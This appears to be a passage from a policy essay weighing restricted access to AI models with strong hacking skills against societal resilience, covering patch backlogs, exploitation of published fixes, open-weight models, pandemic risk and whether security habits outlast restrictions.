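The best measure of the delay's benefit would be the share of those 10,000 flaws that partners repaired before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that figure. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, but open-source software in general was further behind. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones, or 28%, and confirmed over 90% of those. If the rest were about as accurate, roughly 4,000 real and serious flaws had not yet been reviewed.

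### Why repairs took longest

A company can find software flaws faster by buying more computing power, but fixing them takes people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it privately to whoever maintains the code, write a fix, and test that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install the fix. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 20, its backlog grows by 80 a month, and a better tool for finding flaws makes it grow faster.

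AI can help with some of these steps, though it can't make a hospital restart its servers on a busy day. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs, and CyberScoop reports that customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how it compares with the whole process:

Time exposed = time to find + time to repair + time to install − delay

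Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw, two to repair it and three to install the repair everywhere. If restriction delays attackers by five months, defenders are exposed for one month. They could close that gap by lengthening the delay by a month or by installing repairs a month faster. Installing faster would also help with the next flaw, and against attackers who never needed AI.

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, write that a large part of real-world harm comes from flaws that are public but that only some users have patched. AI makes this worse by speeding up attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six releases of Firefox, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered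 to users. The model succeeded every time, though similar attempts on Google Chrome failed. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

Software that runs on websites' servers faces the same kind of race. PHP, for example, had two urgent fixes in October 2026. Suppose ten million servers are vulnerable when a fix comes out. Attackers can start studying the fix at once, while each site's owner has to update quickly or take the site partly offline. If half the remaining vulnerable servers update each day, over 300,000, or about 3%, are still vulnerable after five days.

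Restricting access to the strongest models would make little difference in this example if attackers could turn the fix into an exploit with a model that anyone can buy or download.

### The case for withstanding misuse

Some people assume that attackers will get the tools eventually, and conclude that society should put most of its effort into withstanding misuse. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants the debate to move beyond keeping frontier models away from attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks, and Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users.

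Calling restriction "moot" in June was premature. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A few months' lead is useful if defenders use it to repair software, but Uren was right that the lead would be short.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping capable models scarce would require intrusive enforcement around the world, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They call restriction *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear weapons policy, and prefer *resilience*, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs.

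They also think that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If safety depends on a few companies guarding a few models, one leak can undo it. Several weaker defences can be safer than a single strong one. A single defence that stops 95% of attacks lets through five in every hundred, while four that each stop 70% let through fewer than one, as long as they fail independently.

Finally, a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A fraudulent email and a genuine sales pitch can contain nearly the same words, so a model asked to write one can't distinguish between them. An email filter has more context because it can check the sender and where the links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. These defences also work against someone using a stolen account.

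*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In this framework, societies can adapt in three ways, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. For attacks on hospitals, a law that deters attackers helps to avoid the harmful use, up-to-date software is a defence, and a backup of patient records is a remedy. Warnings aimed at would-be offenders count as avoidance, so on this view shaping use is one part of adaptation.

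Two of the co-authors, Heim and Anderljung, also helped write the proposals described earlier for checking compute customers and limiting misuse. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, which slow the spread of a capability and so give people time to adapt.

Open-weight models can be part of the defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. This is the main weakness of the resilience view even in cybersecurity, because the organisations that most need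 to adapt are often the least able to pay for new software and find staff to run it.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

The resilience view is harder to defend for a pandemic. Millions of deaths can't be reversed the way a company restores its files from a backup. Pathogens also spread while the response is getting started. If infections double every five days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 50 days and a millionfold in 100. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine against a new threat ready within 100 days, about three times as fast as the first covid-19 vaccines.

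Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour, and preparation still helps a lot. At that rate of growth, starting the response two weeks earlier means facing about a seventh as many infections. An earlier start limits a catastrophe, but it doesn't mean society can absorb one.

Delay is therefore worth much more for this kind of harm. Suppose, for example, that making a model freely available would add one percentage point a year to the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. Holding the model back for six months would save 50,000 lives on average, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

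However severe the harm, restricting access works only until another developer publishes a model with the same biological skills. It is unclear when that will happen, because AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The sensible response is to control things an AI model can't supply, such as synthetic DNA, and to build defences while the restriction still works.

The severity of a pandemic also strengthens the case for restraint by open-weight developers. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". That rule is much easier to justify for pandemic pathogens than for finding software flaws, because defenders can also use the ability to find flaws. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework apparently doesn't yet cover open-source models. If so, it leaves out the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

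### Do habits last longer than gates?

Supporters of shaping how people use AI tools expect good habits to carry over when the tools change. No published study appears to have tested this by training people on one AI tool, replacing it with another and checking whether they stayed careful. The nearest evidence comes from security training, where what people learn can fade within four or five months. Without refreshers, good habits may not last even as long as a six-month restriction on access.

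Once a comparable model is public, nobody can restore restrictions on access. An employer can still repeat training, so training is easier to sustain, provided it worked in the first place and the employer keeps paying for it.

Habits also have to fit the new tool. Someone who has learned not to paste client files into a chatbot may still give an AI agent access to the folder that contains them. A general habit, such as asking where the data will go, should carry over better than instructions about which button to press, but that is a guess. Automatic measures are more likely to work. For example, a browser that updates itself protects people who have forgotten their training and people who never had any.

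An employer about to change its AI assistant could test this cheaply. It would randomly assign staff to a lesson on the old assistant, a lesson on general principles or no lesson, then count uploads that broke the rules in the months before and after the switch. If the trained groups' advantage wore off before the switch, they had forgotten the lesson. If it vanished on the day the new assistant arrived, they had learned to be careful only with the old one.
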